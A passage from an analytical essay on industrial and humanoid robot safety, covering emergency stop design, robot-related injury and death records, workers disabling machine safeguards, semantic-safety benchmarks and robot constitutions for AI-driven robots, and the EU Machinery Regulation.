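where *H* is the heat the full reaction releases per kilogram of mixture, *c* is the mixture's heat capacity, and *f* is the fraction that has yet to react. With invented values of 600 kJ/kg for *H* and 2 kJ/kg per degree for *c*, a vessel that starts with everything in it could heat up by 300 °C. If the arm adds the powder slowly enough that only 5% is ever waiting to react, the rise is 15 °C. Halting the arm is now useful, because it cuts off the fuel. This works only if the powder reacts soon after it goes in. In a mixture that is too cold, it can build up and react all at once later.

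If the power goes off while an arm is pouring hot metal, a counterweight could tip the ladle upright and stop the flow, much as the spring kept the gripper's jaws closed. Some processes have no such solution. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after operators shut the reactor down, so the plant has to keep cooling it.

In these cases, the process designers have to restore the harmless option, and the robot's integrator may know little chemistry. Like ISO 10218, the draft standard for self-balancing robots excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal. A firm therefore needs someone responsible for asking what happens if each machine controlled by a stop button stops halfway.

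### A worker whom the robot could help

If a stack of boxes collapses on an operator, a palletising arm with no duty to help can stand idle without breaking a rule. But its designers still have a duty to help, because they can foresee that operators will get into trouble near the machine and can often do something about it cheaply.

In the 1984 accident, nobody could sensibly blame the robot for failing to call for help, but its designers could have fitted an alarm that sounded when the arm stalled. A colleague came because he heard a hose hissing, and an alarm might have brought him within seconds.

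Placing the duty to help on the designer also avoids the conflict that a robot would face if it had to rescue two people at once. The designer meets this duty before anyone is trapped, by fitting the alarm, leaving room for rescuers, and providing a slow manual mode in which a trained supervisor can use the arm to lift boxes. These measures help whoever gets into trouble. They cost money, and the designer has to judge how many to provide, but she does not have to choose which of two people to rescue.

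She should hesitate to program the arm to start a rescue automatically. To lift boxes off an injured person, the arm would have to move close to them, and its sensors may have their position wrong. In a staffed factory, an alarm would provide most of the benefit without that risk.

### When the fallback list is in the wrong order

If one response may be unavailable, designers can give the robot a ranked list of responses, as Parma and colleagues did with their controller. Ranking actions is easier than ranking people's interests, but a fixed order can be wrong in some places. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* says that mobile robots must not stop where they block emergency exits or fire extinguishers. A robot whose list began with "stop where you are" could break this rule.

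A fixed emergency response can itself be dangerous. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up an object at a conveyor, walked away and put it down. In an emergency, it always moved into a standing posture with its arms in a set position, whatever was around it. The researchers simulated emergency stops from moments sampled along the task, and the robot fell or hit something in about 28% of them. Typically its legs stayed in place while its upper body struck an obstacle. The danger was greatest while it was picking up or putting down the object.

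Suppose the robot's list had been "take up the standing posture, and freeze only if that is impossible". Freezing would probably have been safer while the robot leaned over the conveyor with both feet planted, because its arms would not have swung into anything. But freezing could have toppled the robot in mid-stride, so putting freezing first would only have caused failures during walking instead of at the conveyor.

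Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise states from which the emergency response would fail, so that the robot could stop before it entered one. On data from the real robot, the network recognised 94% of the unsafe states but also flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, its most cautious setting recognised over 99% of the unsafe states, and the researchers argue that this satisfies SIL 2, a standard industrial safety level.

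That seems too generous. A success rate of 99% can be enough for a safety function that people need at most once a year, but operators may stop a robot every hour. If 28% of those stops came in unsafe states and the network missed 0.6% of the unsafe ones, it would miss about 1,700 per million hours. For functions in frequent use, SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in that time. The network's detection rate also fell from 89% to 75% on a simulated floor with unusually high friction, because abrupt stops tipped the robot over the edges of its feet in ways the network had not learned. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, later concluded that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide an argument for certification.

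### Designers beforehand, or a person on the spot?

The list cannot get this choice right in advance, so somebody has to make it. Who can do so depends largely on how quickly the danger develops. When a biped falls, people have about a second to react, which is too little time for any bystander to assess the situation and press the right button. The designers must therefore choose the response, even though they will sometimes choose badly.

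A pinned person may survive for minutes, long enough for a rescuer to learn things no designer could have known, such as which way the arm is pressing, whether the person is breathing, and where it hurts. But the rescuer may be frightened and may never have released a brake before. Machine Design's *Robots Attack When Safety Measures are Lacking* describes a mechanic whom a robot pinned between its arm and its base. His rescuers needed several tries to power it down and free him, and had to go down a flight of stairs and around a corner. He had stopped breathing and spent days in a coma.

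Leaving the choice to people on the spot is therefore reasonable only if the firm prepares them for it. BEC Robotics requires at least two trained people to be available whenever its passenger-carrying robot is running, and they must practice the rescue procedure often because a delay could be fatal. A factory could similarly keep the brake release next to the gate, mark which button lowers which joint, and rehearse a rescue with a dummy on every shift.

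The designers' job is to make sure that the robot arm can hold its position until a rescuer can act. If it holds with a force low enough for the trapped person to keep breathing, and an alarm sounds, the rescuer has time to use options that the controller doesn't have. In the two-operator case, for example, a rescuer could free the trapped forearm by lifting away the boxes on its other side, without moving the robot arm.

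## What do injury records say about constrained robots?

Nobody knows how many people industrial robots have injured. For many years, the codes that US officials use to classify workplace accidents had no separate category for robots, so researchers have had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot". Even deaths can be missed. The US public health agency CDC (1985) called the 1984 die-casting accident the first documented robot-related death in the country that NIOSH knew of. But *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes an earlier death at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

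### Counting deaths and injuries

Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and other documents. He found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Thirty-four involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile robots. In at least 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Die-casting and injection-moulding robots accounted for six deaths, and welding robots and robotic forklifts for four each.

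At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. In 12 of these, the task was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault, which are much like the tasks operators enter the palletising cell to do. People probably spend only a small part of their time near robots on maintenance. Nobody records these hours, but if the share were 5% (an invented figure), maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly per hour as everything else people do near robots.

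The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same period, so deaths per robot may have fallen. But the count depends heavily on how researchers search. According to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*, NIOSH researchers had earlier found 61 deaths in the same census for 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more in a shorter period. Layne thinks his own search probably missed some deaths. NIOSH still cites his study in *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a page it updated in October 2026.

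Injury counts are even harder to compare, because each covers a different kind of accident. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries such as amputations. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) summarises a Finnish study of severe accidents, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* gives figures for South Korea.

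| Place and period | What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 |
| United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports | 77 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Workers' compensation claims | 1,076 |
| Finland, 1989–2006 | Severe accidents, three of them fatal | 25 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 |

In most of the Finnish accidents, a worker was inside the robot's working area when it moved in a way they did not expect. Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet, and that measures to limit harm after contact should focus on preventing finger amputations.

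Ohio's claims are the largest of these collections. Of those claims, 85% were for injuries that needed only medical care or kept the person off work for a week or less. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power when the injury happened. Force limits and protective stops can't prevent a back strain from lifting a robot part or a fall while cleaning an idle machine.

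Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for more than a week fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. The evidence for this is weak, because they had no reliable count of workers and so could not calculate injury rates. Injury rates across American industry also roughly halved in those years, and the last year of the data was the first year of the pandemic. The state insurer also does not cover most very large employers, which include many of the heaviest users of robots.

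These claims can't show whether fences work either. In 590, the description was too short to tell whether the robot was in a cage. Of the other 486, 150 involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, but nobody knows how many people worked near each kind. The researchers also classed 76% of claims as "collaborative", but that category included welding and assembly, and few firms had cobots for most of the period, so the figure isn't the share of injuries that cobots caused.

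The claims data cast doubt on the assumption that employers can select and train everyone who works near a robot. Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them involving people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and don't know the workplace, so they may never learn a rule about when to enter the cell.

### Two deaths and the assumptions that failed

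According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, the operator who died in 1984 had worked in die casting for 15 years but had only a week's training on robots. He went inside the safety rail while the robot was running. OSHA's *Robotics* reports that he went in to do maintenance. The back of the robot trapped him against a steel post.

The layout depended on two assumptions. The first was that nobody would enter while the robot was running, but CDC thought the barrier was probably worse at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry. The second was that anyone who did enter would recognise the danger and stay clear. Neither the operator nor his colleagues seem to have realised that the robot's back could crush someone there. People watching a robot naturally look at the gripper, and the operator's long experience with die-casting machines would not have taught him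 to watch the other end.

In November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. It did the same job as the palletising arm, lifting boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots, and The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reports that he was checking the sensor before a test run. According to the police account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), security footage indicated that he moved close to the robot with a box in his hands. This probably triggered the robot, because its sensors were there to identify boxes. The arm grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

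The Independent wrote that the robot had failed to tell the man from a box of vegetables. A police official rejected this, saying that "this wasn't a very sophisticated machine". He seems to be right, since a machine that detects only boxes does not classify people at all. Its designers seem to have assumed that nobody would be holding a box near the sensor. That is reasonable during production, when people stay out of the cell, but not when somebody is testing the sensor.

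Kim reported in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that police thought human error was a more likely cause than a problem with the machine. Even if that early judgment were correct, it would not excuse the design, because anyone who tests a box sensor is likely to hold a box in front of it, and ISO's method requires designers to plan for predictable behavior. A test mode that let the sensor detect a box without starting the arm would have made the same mistake harmless.

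Layne describes three other deaths in which a machine moved when the victim presumably did not expect it to. One person was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when an injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. A third accidentally tripped a light sensor and was struck by a robotic platform. None of these machines was properly shut down. A robot waiting for its next signal looks the same as one that cannot move, so standing still is a safe state only if something prevents the robot from restarting.

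### Why people disable safeguards

Interlocks and light curtains protect people only while they are in use. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied how often people in German metalworking firms disabled these safeguards (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006, published by HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV). About two thirds of the 940 people who answered the main questionnaire were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that about 37% of safeguards were disabled permanently or some of the time, and that this caused almost a quarter of all workplace accidents.

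DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("current figures on tampering") reports a newer online survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people in many industries. They estimated that 27% of machines had a disabled safeguard, 17% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. The problem has not necessarily shrunk, because the first survey's 37% is a share of safeguards and this 27% is a share of machines. Both figures are also estimates by people who chose to answer, and they cover all kinds of machinery, not just robots.

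Even so, these figures can be compared with the reliability of safety electronics. Among 1,000 palletising cells whose gates only just meet performance level d, about four gates a year would fail dangerously. If robot cells resemble the machines in the survey, about 100 of the 1,000 would have a safeguard that someone had permanently disabled, and more reliable switches would do little to protect the people who work in those cells.

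People disable safeguards mainly to save time. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons people gave were about working faster, pressure to perform or higher output. Respondents to the newer survey identified the tasks that most often led people to disable safeguards. Of these respondents, 63% named finding and clearing faults, 52% named setting up machines and 51% named repairs. Several of the people in Layne's study died during the same kinds of task.

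KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) explains why these tasks cause trouble. Many machines have no safe way to do them, because their designers planned only for normal production. Others have a safe mode that blocks the operator's view or makes the work too slow. If a box keeps jamming and the operator can see why only while the arm is moving, she can't find the fault if opening the gate stops the arm.

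Disabling the gate is still dangerous, especially for colleagues who don't know about it. But the company tells her to keep the gate working and also to keep the line running, and the cell's design makes it impossible to do both. The designers removed this conflict from the robot by passing it on to her. They could resolve it for both by adding a window with a clear view of the jam, or a mode in which the arm moves forward slowly, and only while she holds down a button.

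People also seem to disable some types of safeguard more often than others. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that people often or constantly disabled movable guards such as gates. Only 15% said this about light curtains and similar devices, which DGUV thinks interfere less with the work. An integrator who has room for either should take this into account.

About half of respondents knew of a case where a supervisor knew about a disabled safeguard. Where supervisors had tolerated this, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by a disabled safeguard, compared with 18% where they had not. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, since firms with lax supervisors may also have older machines or less training. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a summary of the survey, Otto (2022) calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has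 safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. The problem also extends to machine makers, as 21% of respondents had known a manufacturer's own staff to disable a safeguard.

### Injuries that the limits don't cover

A robot can stay within every limit set for it and still make the jobs around it more harmful. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied robots and injuries in warehouses. Their sample covered more than 140 Amazon sites between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that caused people to miss work, but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

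Whether the total rises depends on the mix. If a fraction *s* of injuries would be severe without robots, the total changes by

−0.40*s* + 0.77(1 − *s*),

which is zero when *s* is about 0.66. Robots therefore increase the total number of injuries unless about two thirds of them would have been severe. A fall in severe injuries could still be worth a larger rise in sprains, but the people who get the sprains may not be the ones who avoid the broken bones.

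George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes the likely causes. Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, which left people with more repetitive work at a faster pace. In online posts, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere.

Warehouses with robots may also differ from those without them in age, size or location, so comparing the two directly could mislead. Burtch and colleagues therefore also used a triple-difference model, which measures how the gap between groups changes rather than the gap itself. Minor injuries at the robotic sites rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays. The pace of work can explain a rise in the busiest weeks more easily than a building's age or location can.

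The news organisation Reveal got a different result for serious injuries when it compared warehouses without adjusting for other differences between them. It found that the rate from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses, according to Engadget. Reveal and Burtch and colleagues may also define serious injuries differently, since Burtch and colleagues class an injury as non-severe if it leads to lighter duties but no missed work. Their study is better evidence of what the robots caused, but Reveal's figure is more relevant to a worker choosing between two warehouses.

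#### Evidence from factories

Several economists have studied factory robots by comparing areas with different levels of exposure to them. They estimate an area's exposure from the industries it had at the start and how quickly each industry later adopted robots, so an area with many car plants counts as highly exposed. This method avoids comparing firms that chose to buy robots with firms that did not, but an area's injury rate can also fall because its most dangerous jobs have disappeared.

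Using this approach for the United States, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers each year. In Germany, where they followed the same people over time, a rise of this size reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%.

*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises two newer studies with different results. In South Korea, Kim (2026) found that exposure to robots reduced workers' compensation claims per worker, especially for permanent disability. In Norway, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) found that robots increased doctor-certified sick leave in manufacturing. Manual workers with routine jobs had more muscle and joint problems, and technical maintenance staff had more injuries.

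These findings may be compatible, because the Korean study measured compensation claims, while the Norwegian one measured sick leave, which workers also take for aches that build up slowly and might never lead to a claim. As in the warehouses, robots may prevent some of the worst injuries while adding strains. The Norwegian result for maintenance staff also fits Layne's finding that most of the deaths he could classify by task happened during maintenance. But the studies cover different countries and industries, so the pattern is only suggestive.

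The effects on mental health are less clear. Gihleb and colleagues found more mental health problems and more drug- and alcohol-related deaths in parts of the United States with more exposure to robots, but no significant effect on mental health in Germany. *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) links exposure to better physical health but more mental stress among Chinese manufacturing workers. Fear of losing a job is a likely reason for the harm, and limits on a robot's speed or force don't address that fear. Stronger job protection might explain why German workers fared better.

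### Were any of these accidents dilemmas?

The machines in the deaths described above probably did not face a dilemma. The Goseong robot would have hurt nobody if it had stayed still when the man approached with the box, and the same is true of the forklift, but nothing in their design made them stay still. Being able to reason about ethics would not have helped unless they could also detect the person.

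That doesn't show that dilemmas are rare, because the descriptions in Ohio's claims are only one to three sentences long, too short to show how often a robot had no good option. If the palletising arm pinned one operator's forearm while another crouched behind it, the claim might read "employee's arm caught between robot and boxes". It would probably not mention the second operator, or that moving the arm back would have hit her.

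Injury records don't include dilemmas that the layout prevented, because no one was hurt. Near misses would be the closest evidence, but DGUV notes that firms usually pay little attention to them. A lack of accidents at one site is also weak evidence of safety. If operators have entered a cell 3,000 times without an injury, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000 per entry, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who enters ten times a shift would be injured about once every 100 shifts.

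Firms could collect better evidence without waiting for people to get hurt. A controller could record how long the gate is open and, at every protective stop, the arm's position, speed and load. Engineers could then look for stops that were harmless only because nobody was standing behind the arm or under its load. After an injury, investigators could also report what else the robot could have done at that moment and whom each alternative would have hurt.

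## Does the strategy still work for mobile robots and robots run by general AI models?

A palletising arm meets the same few situations every day, so its designers can work through them in advance. If a firm replaces it with a humanoid robot run by a general AI model, the new robot might stack boxes, fetch supplies from the storeroom and take spoken instructions from anyone nearby. Someone could ask it to move a ladder or a leaking drum. Its designers can't list every situation it might face, so they can't check that it will always have a permitted action.

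Robots like this often combine a reasoning model, which interprets the scene and the request and plans the steps, with a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of this type that can make a humanoid walk, crouch and tidy a cluttered room. The system also controls two-armed robots without legs.

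### Robbins's list, applied to a humanoid

Robbins held that people need to know five things about a machine before they can build an envelope for it. The first is its training data, about which the firm would know very little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the reasoning model, describes it as a version of the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training on physical reasoning. The firm would know more about any examples it supplied itself. Parada reports that fewer than 200 are typically enough to adapt DeepMind's smaller, on-device model to a new two-armed robot. But those examples teach the model to use a new body, and they don't show the firm what the model learned earlier about ladders or leaking drums.

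The inputs are even less manageable. The robot cell with 20 switches and sensors had about a million combinations of readings. A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The humanoid also receives colour video and speech, and anything said near it could become an instruction.

Its function is vague too. "Help on the shift" is broader than "wash the dishes", which Robbins already thought too imprecise. The firm could narrow the function by limiting which actions the reasoning model can start. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers give the model a set of tools, such as a navigation program or a vision-language-action model, which it calls to carry out tasks. If the only tool were "carry a tote from the rack to the conveyor", the robot could not carry out a request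 to move the leaking drum. The firm would lose much of the generality it had paid for, although it could still add a new job more cheaply than by programming one from scratch.

The outputs include every movement the hardware allows, as they do for the palletising arm. Weak motors and a low top speed restrict these movements whatever the software does. But a humanoid with hands can also pick up a knife or open a valve, and its outputs then include the effects of doing so, so a force limit chosen for bare hands would no longer be enough.

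Most of the protection must then come from the boundaries, the one requirement that the firm can still meet fairly well. Robbins contrasts a robot vacuum, whose owner can check one floor for possible problems, with a guide robot for blind people, which might go anywhere outdoors. A humanoid behind a locked door is closer to the vacuum, provided somebody also controls what comes through the door. If every delivery ends up in its storeroom, the situations inside will keep changing even though the walls don't move.

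#### The machine Robbins left out

Robbins admitted that his list would exclude general AI, since "general is the opposite of precise". This did not worry him in 2019, when he wrote that such AI was "not even on the horizon" and compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. He pointed out that robots had only recently become able to open a door.

That reassurance no longer holds, although robots do not yet match the machine Robbins had in mind, which outperforms people at almost any task. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a software company, repeats DeepMind's published results. The system succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, and its humanoid picked things up from the floor in 45.7% of attempts. But a machine can cause the problem Robbins described without being good at everything,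 as long as it accepts many kinds of input, attempts many tasks and produces many kinds of output, which these robots already do. A clumsy general robot may even be harder to envelop than a skilled one, because its designers also have to plan for dropped objects.

### Where humanoids work, and who may go near them

The best-known humanoid deployments have been far narrower than the job imagined here. Since 2024, Agility Robotics' Digit has moved plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, in a work area that people stay out of while it runs. Humanoids from the company Figure spent much of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. In both jobs, the robots handle known objects in a fixed place and repeat a short sequence of actions all day.

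DeepMind's system was at an earlier stage when it came out in July 2026. Only early-access partners could use its vision-language-action models, and Utomo describes Apollo 2, the humanoid in the demonstrations, as a platform for collecting data whose commercial successor is still to come.

In effect, firms have put a general-purpose body into an ordinary robot cell, which supplies the precise function and boundaries that the robot lacks. This arrangement may not last. Koetsier reported that companies hope to take humanoids out of their cages soon.

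Companies have a reason to want humanoids working outside fences. A fence keeps people clear of a humanoid that might fall over when it loses power, but it also keeps the humanoid away from the places where people want help. If a robot can never leave its cell, a fixed arm will often do the same job faster and can't topple. Firms could get some of the benefit without mixing people and robots by having them use the building at different times. A humanoid could restock the assembly stations at night, behind locked doors, and return to its cell before the morning shift, though someone would first have to check that everyone had left.

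### Inside every limit and still dangerous

Even in an empty building, a robot can do something dangerous while keeping to every limit on speed, separation and force. Suppose somebody asks the humanoid to clear a bench. It picks up an open can of solvent, walks slowly across the room with nobody within three metres, and sets the can down gently next to an electric heater. Ten minutes later the vapour catches fire.

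*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. In its examples, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. These constraints depend on what things are and how they affect each other, whereas a controller can check the *geometric* or physical limits in earlier sections using only positions, speeds and forces.

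Some rules that depend on what an object is can still be turned into physical limits. Two of Sermanet and colleagues' other examples are carrying a wine glass upright and not pointing a knife at a person. Once somebody has labelled the glass and the knife, an engineer can express both rules as limits on angles. For the solvent, the firm can mark a circle around the heater where the robot may not put anything down, remove the heater, or keep solvents in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot open. These are the old methods of regulating the environment and constraining action, and they do not require the robot to understand fire.

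Such rules work only for hazards that somebody has thought of. The palletising arm never needed a rule about solvents because the conveyor brought it only boxes. A robot that handles whatever it finds will sooner or later combine two harmless objects in a dangerous way that nobody anticipated. It then needs some ability to recognise the danger, or a person who recognises it first.

### Rules in ordinary language

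One way to provide that ability is a *robot constitution*, a set of behavioral rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues recall that when asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, roboticists replied that the laws were in English and nobody could program that. Language models have removed this particular obstacle.

Sermanet and colleagues used AI models to generate their rules from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, mostly from cameras on robots and on people doing chores. One model proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it in. The first model then invented a context, several good and bad instructions for the robot, and rules that would exclude the bad instructions. The context matters because grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit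 a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

The ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more often than with human-written rules or no constitution. An automatic process that generated awkward cases and then revised the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Only 1,140 of the benchmark's roughly 2.9 million instructions have human labels.

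A score of 84.3% means a disagreement in roughly one case out of six. Some of these disagreements will be matters of taste, since people were judging desirability as well as danger. The error rate is still much too high for a rule meant to protect workers from fire.

Written rules also bring back conflicts that fixed limits avoid. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model refuses, citing a rule that it should identify and address potential hazards. This duty to help could conflict with itself if two hazards arose at once. Asimov's story *Runaround* describes a related failure, in which a robot circles a pool of fuel because the order to fetch it and the danger to itself are evenly balanced. A factory could avoid much of this by writing its constitution almost entirely as prohibitions, with one duty to call a person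 when something looks wrong. That duty is easier to fulfil when there are two hazards, because the robot can report both in a few seconds even though it may be able to deal with only one.

A short constitution relies more on the underlying model's good judgment. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive one held up better when they made the model adversarial, but each added rule may fit a new situation badly.

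### Can the models recognise danger?

A constitution is useful only if the model can tell when a rule applies. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. They based it on reports from American hospital emergency departments and on industrial robot standards, including ISO 10218. After removing cases on which human raters disagreed, they had 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit on the robot.

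Three of the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were worse at predicting the effects of an action, scoring 74% on whether it would reduce or increase the risk and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. This weakness is worrying in a robot, which has to choose actions. Some models also did much worse with video than with text, by 27 percentage points in one case and 40 in another.

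The images tested whether models could apply a robot's own limits. One instruction set a maximum load of 10 kg per arm and required both arms for anything heavier, up to 20 kg. The model then had to point to the objects in the picture that the robot could handle. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 further examples, in which it listed each object and checked it against the limit before answering. It went on to violate the limits less often than any major model, which suggests that part of the weakness came from too little training on such tasks.

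Scores have since risen quickly. The table gives DeepMind's figures from July 2026, which Utomo copied from a chart. The first column shows how often a model followed safety instructions, and the second shows how well it detected people within a metre.

| Model | Safety instructions | People within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
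| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The robotics model from April did much worse on both tests than the two general models, so a firm shouldn't assume that a model sold for robots is safer. Because the results jumped so much in about four months, the July figures may already be out of date.

The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the July models and tests decisions as well as perception. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. For a factory, asking for help may be the most useful of these, because a robot that stops beside the solvent and asks where to put it needs much less knowledge of chemistry than one that has to decide for itself.

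#### Why a good score is not a safety function

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. A light curtain does a similar job, but far more reliably. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and every error in the table counts as a missed person, the model's 7% error rate would mean 700,000 misses in a million hours. A safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure in that time. The comparison is rough, because a robot that misses someone in one picture may notice them in the next, but a more careful count would not close a gap that large.

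Camera images may also arrive too slowly. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres between images, so they could cross the one-metre zone and touch the robot before the model received another image.

Google DeepMind does not present the model as a replacement for certified equipment. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for ER 2 forbids users to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read strictly, the ban covers most places where a strong robot works near people, unless something else prevents the injury.

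### A filter around a learned controller

A safety filter like the ones described earlier can fill this role. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) outlines such a layered design, in which the AI models reason about meaning and call on lower-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. Engineers can then leave the vision-language-action model as a black box, as Robbins hoped envelopes would allow.

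A learned controller does make filtering harder in one respect. A robot has to touch things to work. The integrator of a palletising cell can specify in advance that the gripper may touch only boxes and the pallet, but a general robot gets a new target with every instruction. If somebody asks for the blue cup, the filter has to allow contact with the cup and prevent contact with the glass beside it, and a separate AI model has to work out which is which. If the model picks the wrong object, the filter will block contact with the cup and let the hand close on the glass. Even if the filter's mathematics is sound, its guarantee now depends on the model identifying objects correctly.

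The filter can avoid this dependence for people by using a certified scanner to detect them and forbidding the robot to touch anyone. Designers should probably check for people and objects separately, using a simple, reliable method for people and a more sophisticated but less reliable one for objects.

Filtering can also make the robot worse at its task. In Parma and colleagues' simulations, a filtered arm missed some of its target points even with an ordinary planner. Filtering may affect a learned model more, because a corrected movement can leave the robot in a position unlike any in its training, and its next command may be worse. Learned models often have modest success rates even without a filter. DeepMind's humanoid picked objects up from a table in 68.4% of attempts, and a filter can't make the failed attempts succeed. It can keep the arm from hitting someone after a failed grasp,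 but it can't detect that the object is now balanced on the edge of the table.

The filter would also fail to detect the solvent, because it represents the can only as a shape with a position and the place beside the heater as free space. For this reason, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining layers in its model card for the on-device version, with a reasoning model to cover semantic safety. The card also puts the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside the on-device model's scope, because DeepMind evaluated that model mainly on two-armed tasks at a fixed station.

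Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. DeepMind compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Suppose a reasoning model misses 2% of dangerous requests and a supervisor who reviews them misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2% of dangerous requests get past both. But if a solvent is in an unlabelled can, the model and the supervisor may both mistake it for water, and then the second check adds almost nothing. Labelling the can would improve both layers and cost much less than a better model.

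### What European law will require

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive. Under the regulation, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour", roughly those that use machine learning and operate with some autonomy, must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions made by software.

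The rule turns two of Robbins's requirements, function and boundaries, into law. For a humanoid, the movement space is easier to define than the task, since walls, doors and software limits can mark it out. If a manufacturer could define the task as "whatever the user asks", the rule would not exclude any tasks. Authorities could instead insist on a short list of jobs. This would exclude much of what makes a general robot attractive, but it fits the rule's purpose better because a risk assessment has to address specific tasks.

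Under the regulation, manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines can choose between enclosing the area where the machines move, fitting them with devices that detect people and obstacles, and doing both. A firm that removes the enclosure therefore relies on detection, so the main question is how reliable the devices are.

#### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct requirements

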